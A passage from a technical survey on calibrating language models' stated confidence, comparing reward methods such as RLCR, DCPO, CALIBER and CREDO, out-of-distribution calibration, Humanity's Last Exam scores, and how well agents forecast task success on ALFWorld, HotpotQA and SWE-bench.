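The proof doesn't contradict the RLCR theorem. The theorem identifies where the reward is highest for a model that can choose both its answer and its stated confidence, while the proof describes one step of training for a model that can't change the confidence attached to each solution. Even a real conflict at that step would not change where the reward is highest.

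Something else must explain the accuracy that RLCR loses in practice, and its reward suggests a possible cause. At a given confidence *q*, a right answer earns more than a wrong one by

$$1-(1-q)^2+q^2=2q$$

Under RLVR, a correct answer always earns 1 more than an incorrect one. Under RLCR, this margin is larger than 1 when confidence is above 50% and smaller when it is below, falling to 0.2 at 10% confidence. This weaker reward for correctness at low confidence would fit accuracy losses concentrated on very hard problems such as AIME's. However, the AIME sets are small, and GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which could offset part of the effect.

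Applying the same reward to reasoning and confidence tokens may also contribute. If all eight solutions to a problem are right, plain RLVR leaves the model unchanged because no solution scores above the average. RLCR still favours the solutions with higher stated confidence and reinforces every token in them, including reasoning that was no better than the reasoning in the others. DCPO avoids this because its confidence reward affects only the confidence tokens.

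### Reruns by other groups

Several later studies trained both RLVR and RLCR models, usually as baselines for a new method. They include *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The table shows accuracy on tasks like those used in training.

| Study | Model and task | RLVR | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | – |
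| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 72.9% | 72.7% | – |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, maths | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 56.9% | 54.8% | – |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B, maths | 66.6% | 66.0% | – |
| Lee and Lee | Llama 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, maths | 59.5% | 52.1% | – |
| *CALIBER* | Cohere 7B, maths | 78.9% | 78.6% | – |
| *CALIBER* | Cohere 30B, maths | 83.3% | 82.6% | – |
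| *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* | Qwen3-8B, maths | 64.2% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, maths | 70.6% | 68.2% | 72.2% |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, code | 58.1% | 55.3% | 57.6% |

RLCR was less accurate than RLVR in ten of the 11 comparisons, by less than three points in eight of those ten. RLCR therefore typically loses a little accuracy, but its three maths results on Qwen3-8B outside the DCPO paper range from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 1.1, so details of the training set-up matter. DCPO was at least as accurate as RLVR in three of four comparisons and half a point less accurate in the other.

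The results on DCPO's calibration are less consistent. In the rerun by Fan and colleagues, with three random seeds, DCPO had a worse ECE than RLCR on maths (0.217 against 0.159) and code (0.153 against 0.075). In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors*, DCPO's ECE was slightly better than RLCR's on maths.

The DCPO reward penalises the absolute distance from the target, which Tan and colleagues point out is not a proper scoring rule. This could explain the poor results. Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time and can't tell its right solutions from its wrong ones. The target is then 0.8 in 60% of cases and 0.3 in the other 40%. The average distance is smallest at 0.8, so the model earns the most reward by stating 80%. Squaring the distance would fix this, because the model would then do best by stating the average target, 60%.

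### Confidence that starts in a narrow range

Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values that the model writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that three open models stated less than 50% confidence in under 5% of their responses to maths problems, even though many answers were wrong. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC didn't rise. The model had mostly moved between a few high confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

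Their explanation concerns the size of the training updates. If the model states the value *c_i* with probability π_i, and that value has an expected reward of *u_i*, then the gradient for its logit is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i-\bar u)$$

where *ū* is the average reward over all the values that the model might state. Suppose that the true chance of success is 40%, and that the model states 95% in 99% of cases and 40% in the remaining 1%. The gradient toward stating 40% is then 0.003. If the model stated each value half the time, the gradient would be 0.076, about 25 times as large. In a group of eight responses, a value with a probability of 1% appears at all only about 8% of the time.

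The remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning:

1. The model answers each training question 50 times.
2. Each response gets a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on the question and 1 or 0 for the response itself.
3. The researchers draw equal numbers of responses for each target value, since 61% of the raw targets are exactly 0 or 1.
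4. The model learns the confidence figure from every response, but learns the reasoning only from correct ones.

Starting RLCR from this point lowered its ECE on maths from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised its AUROC from 0.824 to 0.863. Calibration and discrimination also improved for the other four confidence-training methods in the study, including DCPO. Average accuracy rose by 1.2 points on maths and 1.5 on general questions, whereas it fell after the warm-up with DeepSeek-R1's analyses. The difference may be that this time the model learned from its own responses.

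### More than one confidence figure

As an earlier section explained, the ideal confidence before reasoning differs from the ideal confidence afterwards. *CALIBER*, from Cohere Labs, trains a model to state its confidence at both points. The reward uses squared error to compare the confidence stated before reasoning with the share of sampled solutions that were correct, and the confidence stated afterwards with the correctness of the solution the model has just written.

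Training both figures from the start failed. Every solution in a group has the same target for the first figure, so the reward for that figure varied little and the other rewards outweighed it. The researchers therefore trained the first figure alone for 400 of the 500 steps on a 7-billion-parameter model, and for 100 steps on a 30-billion-parameter model.

On the smaller model, *CALIBER* had an ECE of 0.028 on maths, compared with 0.092 for RLCR and 0.059 for a simplified DCPO that didn't separate the credit. On the larger model, the figures were much closer, at 0.022, 0.029 and 0.027. The researchers chose each method's best checkpoint using the same maths questions they reported results on, so all the figures are probably somewhat better than they would be on new questions. A method that stated confidence only before reasoning had an ECE of 0.023 on the larger model, but it gave nearly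 the same confidence for every question and had an AUROC of 0.508.

Swapping the two targets raised ECE from 0.022 to 0.087 on the larger model but lowered it slightly, from 0.028 to 0.024, on the smaller one. The evidence for matching each figure to its own target is therefore mixed on familiar maths problems. It is stronger on unfamiliar questions, where the matched version had a lower ECE in all six comparisons.

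Lee and Lee have the model give two confidence scores at the end, one for its answer and one for its reasoning. Their reward penalises a difference between the two scores when the answer is right, and adds a penalty for confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. In-domain ECE was 0.18 on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.22 for RLCR, and 0.15 on Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.16. Accuracy stayed within half a point of RLVR's on both models.

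This method doesn't grade the reasoning, so the improvement may not come from the model judging its reasoning better. The extra penalty also makes the reward favour underconfidence. With both penalty weights at 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right would earn the most reward on average by stating 40%. Lowering stated confidence in this way reduces an overconfident model's ECE, regardless of what the model has learned about its reasoning.

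### Numbers written as tokens

In all these methods, the model writes its confidence as text, sampling the digits one token at a time. Fan and colleagues identify two costs. If the sampled figure has an average *q̄* and a variance *v*, its expected squared distance from a target *t* is

$$(\bar q-t)^2+v$$

so the randomness adds error even when the average is right. A model can avoid this penalty by always writing the same figure in the same situation. In practice, models trained with GRPO, RLCR and DCPO used fewer than ten values to any real extent, and right and wrong answers often shared one.

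The other drawback is that a reward only scores the figure the model wrote. If the model states 90% and the target is 60%, the reward is −0.09, which doesn't show whether a higher or lower figure would have been better. Other figures have to be sampled during training to determine that.

Their method, CREDO, replaces the written figure with a differentiable readout. They reserve two tokens in the vocabulary, H and L, and compute confidence from their logits at a fixed position after the answer:

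$$c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_H-z_L)}}$$

This can take any value between 0 and 1 and involves no sampling. The training loss is (*c* − *t*)², and its derivative directly gives the direction and size of the correction. Ordinary reinforcement learning still trains the answer. CREDO also gives more weight to solutions whose outcome was far from the model's confidence, such as confident mistakes. Removing this weighting lowered accuracy on maths and code.

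On both tasks, CREDO had the best accuracy, ECE, AUROC and Brier score of the methods compared. On maths, 98.6% of the more confident half of its answers were right, compared with 95.8% for DCPO and 95.2% for RLCR, though some of that lead reflects its higher overall accuracy. An operator could choose from 372 confidence thresholds on maths with CREDO, 22 with DCPO and 15 with RLCR.

Part of the benefit is available without retraining. For the older methods, Fan and colleagues also averaged the confidence figures the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. On maths, this raised AUROC from 0.775 to 0.864 for plain GRPO and from 0.831 to 0.852 for RLCR, but hardly changed ECE. Sampling had hidden some of the models' information about which answers were doubtful, but it was not the main cause of their miscalibration.

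The readout is a form of token-probability confidence, so ordinary users would see it only if the provider displayed it.

### Model sizes and developers

The largest model in any of these experiments had 30 billion parameters, and most had 8 billion or fewer. It is unclear how much the refinements would matter at a larger scale. In the *CALIBER* study, RLCR's ECE fell from 0.092 at 7 billion parameters to 0.029 at 30 billion, where it left little to improve. CREDO's calibration advantage, however, grew between 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters.

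Some of the research comes from companies that build large models. CREDO came from two universities and Alibaba's Qwen unit. At ByteDance's Seed group, Wu, Liu and colleagues (*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths with proper scoring rules. On SimpleQA's factual questions, its calibration error was similar to those of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly.

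These experiments used small open models and do not show how any company trains its frontier models. The model documentation that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed doesn't settle the question either, because a developer could be using such rewards without disclosing it.

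## Does calibration hold on questions unlike the training data?

RLCR can bring a model close to perfect calibration on the kind of questions it trained on, but the model's ECE rose from 0.03 on those questions to 0.21 on other datasets. In the 2021 list, calibration on unfamiliar data was "the greater challenge". Researchers have tested two kinds of unfamiliar questions, those from a new subject and those much harder than the training questions.

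### Predicting "I know" before answering

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained language models to estimate, before answering a question, the probability that they would answer it correctly. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know". Unlike P(True), it does not depend on a particular answer.

To make the training labels, Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each question 30 times. If 20 answers were right and 10 were wrong, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They added a small output layer, or head, that reads the model's internal state at the last token of the question and produces a single probability *p*. They then trained the head and the whole model with log loss, which for this question is

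$$-20\ln p-10\ln(1-p)$$

This is smallest when *p* is two thirds, so the head should learn the model's success rate. A high success rate doesn't always indicate knowledge. For example, a model that picks numbers between 1 and 100 at random will be right about three quarters of the time when asked for a composite number in that range.

After training only on TriviaQA, the largest model's head was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. The researchers also tested it on other tasks and compared it with a version trained on trivia, arithmetic, missing words in stories and Python functions. Neither version was trained on GSM8K's school maths problems. For these scores, a model "knows" the answer to a question if more than half of its sampled answers were right.

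| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing words in stories | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

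The trivia-trained head could partly separate answerable from unanswerable questions on every task. It separated them even better on arithmetic than on trivia, but the probabilities it gave were wrong, and its Brier score was more than four times that of the head trained on arithmetic. On the story task, it gave low probabilities to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get.

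The trivia-trained head was mostly underconfident on unfamiliar tasks. Training on four tasks improved calibration on GSM8K but made the model overconfident there. Because the error can go in either direction, a supervisor can't correct for unfamiliar questions simply by lowering every confidence score.

The head did respond to relevant information it had never seen in training. P(IK) was 18% for a question about which US state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and it rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. Hints toward the correct solution of a maths problem also raised P(IK) more than hints toward a wrong one, although the wrong hints still raised it somewhat.

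P(IK) might measure only how hard a question is for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. Model A gave an average P(IK) of 46.3% to trivia questions that only it answered correctly, and 40.8% to questions that only model B did. Model B gave 47.7% to the questions that only it answered correctly and 40.9% to those that only A did. Each P(IK) head had learned something specific to its model, but the effect was small.

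### What a model learns from predicting its own accuracy

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated which signal this kind of training teaches a model to use. They trained ten small open models, including versions of Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi, to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The five datasets were the medical exam set MedMCQA and four- and ten-option versions of both MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU) and a set of generated arithmetic problems.

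The models answered without a chain of thought, so a model's accuracy on a question was the probability it assigned to the correct option. Each dataset's test questions came from topics absent from its training questions. The medical test topics were ophthalmology, physiology and skin. The arithmetic test topic was multiplication by a one-digit number, which is close to the training topics of one-digit addition and two-digit multiplication.

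Before training, the models' stated percentages had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy on the test questions. After training, the correlation was 0.73. Part of the rise may come from the researchers replacing the written percentage with a probe, a small layer that computes a number from the model's internal state.

Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with a second quantity, output consistency, which measures how concentrated a model's probabilities are on one option. With *M* options and entropy *H*, it is

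$$1-\frac{H}{\ln M}$$

It is 1 when one option has all the probability and 0 when every option has the same probability. It doesn't depend on which option is correct, as three imaginary questions with four options show:

| Question | Correct option | Other options | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | 97% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| The model has no idea | 25% | 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0 |
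| The model has learned a misconception | 1% | 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |

A confidence score based on output consistency or agreement among samples would be as high for a misconception the model reliably repeats as for a correct answer. A supervisor could use it to spot questions where the model is guessing, but not those it reliably gets wrong.

When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on medical questions, its confidence on held-out medical topics correlated more strongly with output consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it almost always chose the same wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its true accuracy was lower on many questions. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with output consistency (0.84).

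The next table gives the average difference between the two correlations. Positive values mean that confidence followed accuracy more closely than it followed output consistency, and negative values mean the reverse.

| Trained on | Tested on | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Held-out topic of the same dataset | +0.27 |
| Arithmetic | Both arithmetic datasets | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA | −0.14 |
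| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | Held-out topics of the same dataset | −0.12 |
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All five datasets | −0.13 |

The negative differences are fairly small because the two quantities overlap. A capable model is usually right when it strongly favours one option, so output consistency is a useful guide on most questions. But output consistency fails when the model is confidently wrong, and those are the mistakes a monitor most needs to find.

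A model that learns to base its confidence on how consistent its outputs are can be miscalibrated on a new subject. Suppose that it strongly favours one option on each of 100 familiar questions and is right on 95 of them. It learns to give such answers 95% confidence. If it favours one option about as strongly on 100 questions in a new subject but is right on only 70, it will still give those answers 95% confidence, because the consistency of its outputs doesn't reflect the drop in accuracy.

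Yax and colleagues also measured how far each of 38,581 test questions was from its 100 most similar training questions. The greater the distance, the closer confidence was to output consistency rather than accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Arithmetic questions are also much more uniform than medical ones, which could make a model's accuracy on them easier to learn regardless of distance.

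Changes in confidence during training support the idea that models learn which training questions they get wrong without learning to detect errors in general. Early in training, confidence began to follow the consistency of the models' outputs. With more training on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, confidence came to match accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on the held-out topics.

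A model's output consistency is easy to calculate from its final logits, so a probe at the end of the network might just copy it. Yax and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments with the probe halfway through the network. Confidence still followed output consistency on the medical and MMLU-Pro questions, but accuracy's advantage on arithmetic fell from 0.27 to 0.02. This means the signal that carries over to new subjects is available well before the model produces its output.

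Their explanation is that a model has access only to what it has learned, so it may be as confident in a falsehood as in a fact. They suggest that such errors may be impossible to detect from inside the model. Since their models were small and couldn't reason before answering, the results don't show whether a chain of thought would expose some of these mistakes.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), released in 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is the best-known test of confidence on very hard questions. It has 2,500 expert-level questions in dozens of subjects, and models give a confidence score with each answer. The exam reports root-mean-square calibration error, which is similar to ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them.

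The first results, in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), were very poor. GPT-4o answered 2.7% of questions correctly, with a calibration error of 89 points, and o1 answered 8.0% correctly, with an error of 83. DeepSeek-R1 did somewhat better, with 8.5% accuracy and an error of 73.

Accuracy has since risen from 8% to 74.2%, the score Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). If a model always stated 90% confidence, that rise alone would cut its calibration error from 82 points to 15.8.

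Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard gives more recent calibration errors. The last column of the table shows the calibration error a model would have at the same accuracy if it always stated 90% confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always stated 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 87 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 58 |
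| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 56 |
| Third on the leaderboard | 46.4% | 51 | 44 |
| Second on the leaderboard | 46.5% | 20 | 44 |
| First on the leaderboard | 54.8% | 39 | 35 |

The leaderboard lists a calibration error for 53 models, and 38 of those errors are within ten points of the constant forecaster's. The error fell by 44 points from o1 to the leading model, and the rise in accuracy alone would have lowered the constant forecaster's error by 47 points. Most of the improvement on this exam could therefore have happened without any change in how models state confidence.

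The other 15 models did better than the constant forecaster, some by a wide margin. The second and third models on the leaderboard have almost the same accuracy, but their root-mean-square errors are 20 and 51. This error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the second model's average confidence was at most 66.5%. At least one leading model is therefore much more cautious on very hard questions than its competitors.

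Two features of the exam make models look more overconfident than they are. The first is that human reviewers considered a question with an exact answer only if several frontier models had answered it incorrectly. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 80% confidence on 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. If the organisers keep only those 20, the model has 80% confidence and 0% accuracy on them. The effect is strongest for the models that the organisers used to filter questions, but it also applies to newer models that make the same mistakes.

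The exam also contained wrong reference answers. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports results before and after corrections. On the full set, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 40.4% to 48.2% and its calibration error fell from 56 to 49. On the revised questions alone, accuracy rose from 19.0% to 48.9% and calibration error fell from 74 to 45. In both cases, calibration error fell by almost as much as accuracy rose, as it would if the model's confidence had hardly changed. But an error of 49 is still very large, so faulty answers explain only a small part of the overconfidence.

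These problems matter because CAIS uses the exam to compare the safety of models. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* lists miscalibration on HLE as one of six tests in its Risk Index, where a lower score means a safer model. A developer can improve this part of the score just by making a model more accurate. Ren and colleagues found a weak link between accuracy and calibration error, but they measured that error using answer-option probabilities, not stated confidence.

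Unsolved research problems are harder still. The 87 that Khaitan and colleagues gave to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra fall into bands by the model's forecast:

| Forecast chance of success | Problems | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–69% | 61 | 3 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The success rate rose from 5% in the lowest band to 38% for forecasts of 80–89%, but it was far below the forecast in every band. A mathematician could use the forecasts to decide which problem to try first, but not to estimate how many attempts would succeed.

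### Do corrections transfer between datasets?

If a model ranks its answers well on new questions but gives them the wrong probabilities, a correction fitted on other questions might fix the probabilities. This works only if answers with the same raw confidence are about equally accurate on both sets of questions. For example, a temperature of 2.5 turns a raw confidence of 97% into 80% on a question with two options. The table applies this temperature to answers with a raw confidence of 97% in three imaginary datasets.

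| Dataset | Right | Gap before correction | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one used for fitting | 80% | 17 points too high | None |
| A harder one | 60% | 37 points too high | 20 points too high |
| An easier one | 95% | 2 points too high | 15 points too low |

The correction removes the whole gap on the first dataset and less than half of it on the harder one, and it makes calibration worse on the easier one. The order of the answers within each dataset stays the same, which is why a shift can ruin calibration without harming discrimination.

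The real temperatures in earlier sections had similarly varied results. The one that Kadavath and colleagues used improved calibration on all three of their evaluations, but the one that Desai and Durrett fitted did not improve BERT's calibration on HellaSwag.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* tested transfer with a method that learns from agreement between a model's answers, without needing the correct ones. The researchers fitted it on maths problems in some languages and tested it on problems in other languages. The average ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for uncorrected token probabilities. The method also did best when they moved it between two maths datasets and between sets of factual questions.

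A variant that started from token probabilities was less robust. It had a low ECE on questions like those used for fitting, but when the researchers applied it to a different maths dataset, it did worse than the uncorrected probabilities. They suggest that the relationship between token probability and agreement changes between datasets, as in the imaginary example. The method's formal guarantee also assumes that new questions resemble those used for fitting, so it no longer applies after a shift.

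Part of the benefit of retraining a model can also carry over to questions unlike its training data. On such questions, training with RLCR still resulted in about half the calibration error of training with plain RLVR.

Many researchers avoid the problem by fitting a new correction for each dataset. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes this as standard practice. It argues that the step is necessary and takes few resources, and compares it to adapting a model to a new domain with a small amount of data. This is reasonable for a company that uses a model for one stable task and can mark a sample of its answers. But the published results measure how well a correction works on the dataset it was fitted for, and a supervisor facing a new kind of question has no marked answers to fit a new correction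 to.

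## Can an agent tell whether its task will succeed?

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor. Researchers call the sequence of steps, tool calls and results a trajectory. A supervisor mainly wants to know whether the final result will be right. As with the claims in a long answer, they can't work this out from the confidence in each step, even if it is perfectly calibrated.

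Suppose a task has two steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and both must succeed. In 100 runs, each step fails ten times. If both steps fail in the same ten runs, 90 runs succeed. If they fail in different runs, only 80 do. For success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation ρ between the two outcomes, the chance that both steps succeed is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

which here is 0.81 + 0.09ρ. Independent steps would give 81%.

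The range becomes much wider on longer tasks. With twenty steps that each succeed 95% of the time, 100 runs contain 100 failed steps, and the result depends on where those failures fall:

| Where the 100 failed steps fall | Runs that succeed |
|---|---|
| All in the same five runs | 95 |
| Independently of each other | About 36 |
| Exactly one in every run | 0 |

In all three cases the agent could state 95% confidence at every step and be perfectly calibrated about its steps.

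Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, formalise the problem and give a product that does work:

$$P(\text{success})=q_1\times q_2\times\cdots\times q_T$$

*q_t* is the chance that step *t* succeeds given that every earlier step did. An agent's ordinary confidence in a step isn't conditioned on the earlier steps succeeding. In the table's last row, the final *q* is 0 because only five runs reach the last step without a failure, and all five fail there.

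Early mistakes often lead to later ones, so failures tend to cluster in the same runs. Multiplying the steps' success rates therefore underestimates the chance that a run has no mistakes. Lin and colleagues measured this in ALFWorld, a simulated household where a text-based agent finds and moves objects. A built-in planner can check after each action whether the agent has moved further from its goal. For an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B, the product of the success rates for the first 20 steps was 49%, but 62% of runs had no wrong step in those 20. At 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%.

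Multiplying the confidence an agent states for each step usually overestimates its chance of completing the task, because overconfidence compounds. If a model states 95% confidence on each of four independent questions but has an 80% chance of answering each correctly, it is overconfident by 15 points per question. The product of its stated confidences is 81%, but its chance of answering all four correctly is 41%, a gap of 40 points. In an experiment with chains of four questions, Lin and colleagues found ECE between 0.16 and 0.20 for single answers and between 0.36 and 0.53 for whole chains.

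### Retries and faulty tools

The product formula assumes that one failed step ruins the task, but agents can often try again. Suppose a task has five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success. Without retries, the task succeeds 33% of the time. If the agent notices every failure and can retry once, each step's chance of success rises to 96% and the task's to 82%. If it notices only half of its failures, the task's chance is 53%. The outcome therefore depends on how well the agent detects its mistakes, and its confidence in each step may not reflect that ability.

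Correcting a mistake also uses up steps. In ALFWorld, the first wrong step came about a third of the way through a run for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama 3.1 8B. Both models stated about 85% confidence in that step on average. In about six out of ten runs with a mistake, the agent later got back to a point where the planner's remaining route was as short as it had been before the mistake. Yet no more than one in ten of these runs completed the task within the 50-step limit. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent correcting the mistake, though mistakes may also be more common on tasks that the agent would have failed anyway.

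Tools add errors that the model can't detect by examining its own knowledge. An agent might choose the right flight search 98% of the time, while the search tool returns an outdated price 10% of the time. The agent's 98% confidence in its choice of search is correct, but its chance of getting the right price is about 88%. Checking a second source might help, but repeating the search won't if the tool returns the same outdated price.

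### Calibration at checkpoints

Because step confidence is a poor guide to whether the whole task will succeed, researchers can instead ask the agent for the probability of success, and ask again as the work proceeds. Lin and colleagues call these forecasts calibrated if they match the actual success rate at each checkpoint separately, so that, for example, 70% of the runs with a 70% forecast succeed. Their summary measure, trajectory-checkpoint ECE, pools the forecasts from all checkpoints and applies the usual ECE formula, using the final result of the run as the outcome for each forecast.

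Pooling the checkpoints can hide large errors. A forecast that is too low early in a run and too high later may look well calibrated overall. They therefore also report a signed gap for each step *t*:

$$g(t)=\text{average forecast at step }t-\text{success rate of runs that reach step }t$$

The first test used an agent based on Qwen2.5-32B, which answered 300 HotpotQA questions by searching for articles, taking at most six steps per question. The pooled ECE was 0.125, but the signed gap rose from −0.166 at the first step to +0.320 at the sixth, so the agent went from underconfident to overconfident.

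The agent did not treat a long search as a sign of likely failure. The gaps imply that its average forecast was about 49% at the first step and still 45% at the sixth, but the runs that lasted that long were much less likely to succeed. Most of the 300 runs finished in three steps, and 66% of all runs succeeded, compared with only 13% of the 15 that reached the sixth step.

An order-preserving correction fitted to all the checkpoints together cut the pooled expected calibration error to 0.028, which looks close to perfect, but it left the overconfidence at late checkpoints almost unchanged.

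The late overconfidence also appeared in the other three models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested in August 2026 on the same HotpotQA questions, answered more of them correctly than Qwen2.5-32B (72% against 66%), but its pooled ECE was about twice as high, at 0.248, and it was overconfident at every step. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's gap went from −0.117 over the first ten steps to +0.420 over the last ten, and Llama 3.1 8B's went from +0.301 to +0.832. In the same late steps, both ALFWorld agents were underconfident about their individual actions, so their calibration on actions did not indicate their calibration on the task, or vice versa.

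### A baseline that only counts steps

If long runs tend to fail, a monitor could forecast success from the step number alone. Lin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to do this and compared its forecasts with those the agents stated.

| Agent and task | ECE, stated forecast | ECE, step number | AUROC, stated forecast | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
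| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

The step number gave better calibrated forecasts than the agents' stated ones for all three agents, as expected, since it was fitted to their results. It also separated successes from failures much better in ALFWorld, where successful runs end early and failing ones continue to the limit. Llama's stated forecasts were usually higher in runs that failed. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B's stated forecasts ranked runs slightly better than the step number did, but the difference was not significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Only Gemini's stated forecasts clearly ranked runs better than the step number. Gemini's runs were so short and uniform that the step number had an AUROC of 0.495, no better than chance.

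A running product of step confidences ranked Qwen3.5-9B's runs about as well as the step number did, with an AUROC of 0.732. The product can only fall as a run continues, so it partly reflects the number of steps taken.

Any method meant to measure an agent's uncertainty should therefore have to beat this baseline. But the baseline can't distinguish between runs at the start, when they all have the same step number, and that is when someone deciding whether to give an agent a task needs a forecast.

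### Software agents before, during and after the work

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict, before trying each of 1,140 short Python problems, whether they would solve it. All the models were overconfident, though most did better than chance at telling which problems they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family, where successive models became less overconfident and better at telling the problems apart.

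They then gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls and gave a new forecast after every one. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the forecasts to improve as the agents learned more about the task. Discrimination was significantly better after the work than at the first step for only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

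Frontier agents from a few months later show the same overconfidence on harder tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 100 lines of code across four files. A second copy of the same model estimated the agent's chance of success before the work, when it could read the code but not run it; during the work, when it saw the agent's steps so far; and afterwards, when it reviewed the finished change, known as a patch.

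| Agent | Tasks solved | Estimate at 25% of the run | Estimate at 75% of the run | Estimate after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the work than after seeing the patch, but with only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, the model estimated a 45% chance of success before the work because the solution depended on technical names it couldn't look up. It raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a sensible-looking patch, which turned out to fail.

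The estimates fell during the work, but by similar amounts in successful and failed runs. By the 75% mark, Claude was underconfident, estimating a 17% success rate when the true rate was 27%, and its AUROC was 0.52. GPT-5.2-Codex's lower estimates were better calibrated on average but did not help identify which runs to stop. Only Gemini became better at distinguishing successful runs from failures during the work, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

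This falling confidence seems to contradict the late overconfidence in ALFWorld and HotpotQA. The results differ partly because of the choice of checkpoints. Every run has a 75% mark, so all 100 tasks count at each stage, whereas only the long and mostly unsuccessful runs reach a late step number. A live monitor can't use the 75% mark, because nobody knows yet how long the run will last. The instructions also differed. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent about its own chances, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy to evaluate the run and consider signs of confusion, which may have encouraged doubt.

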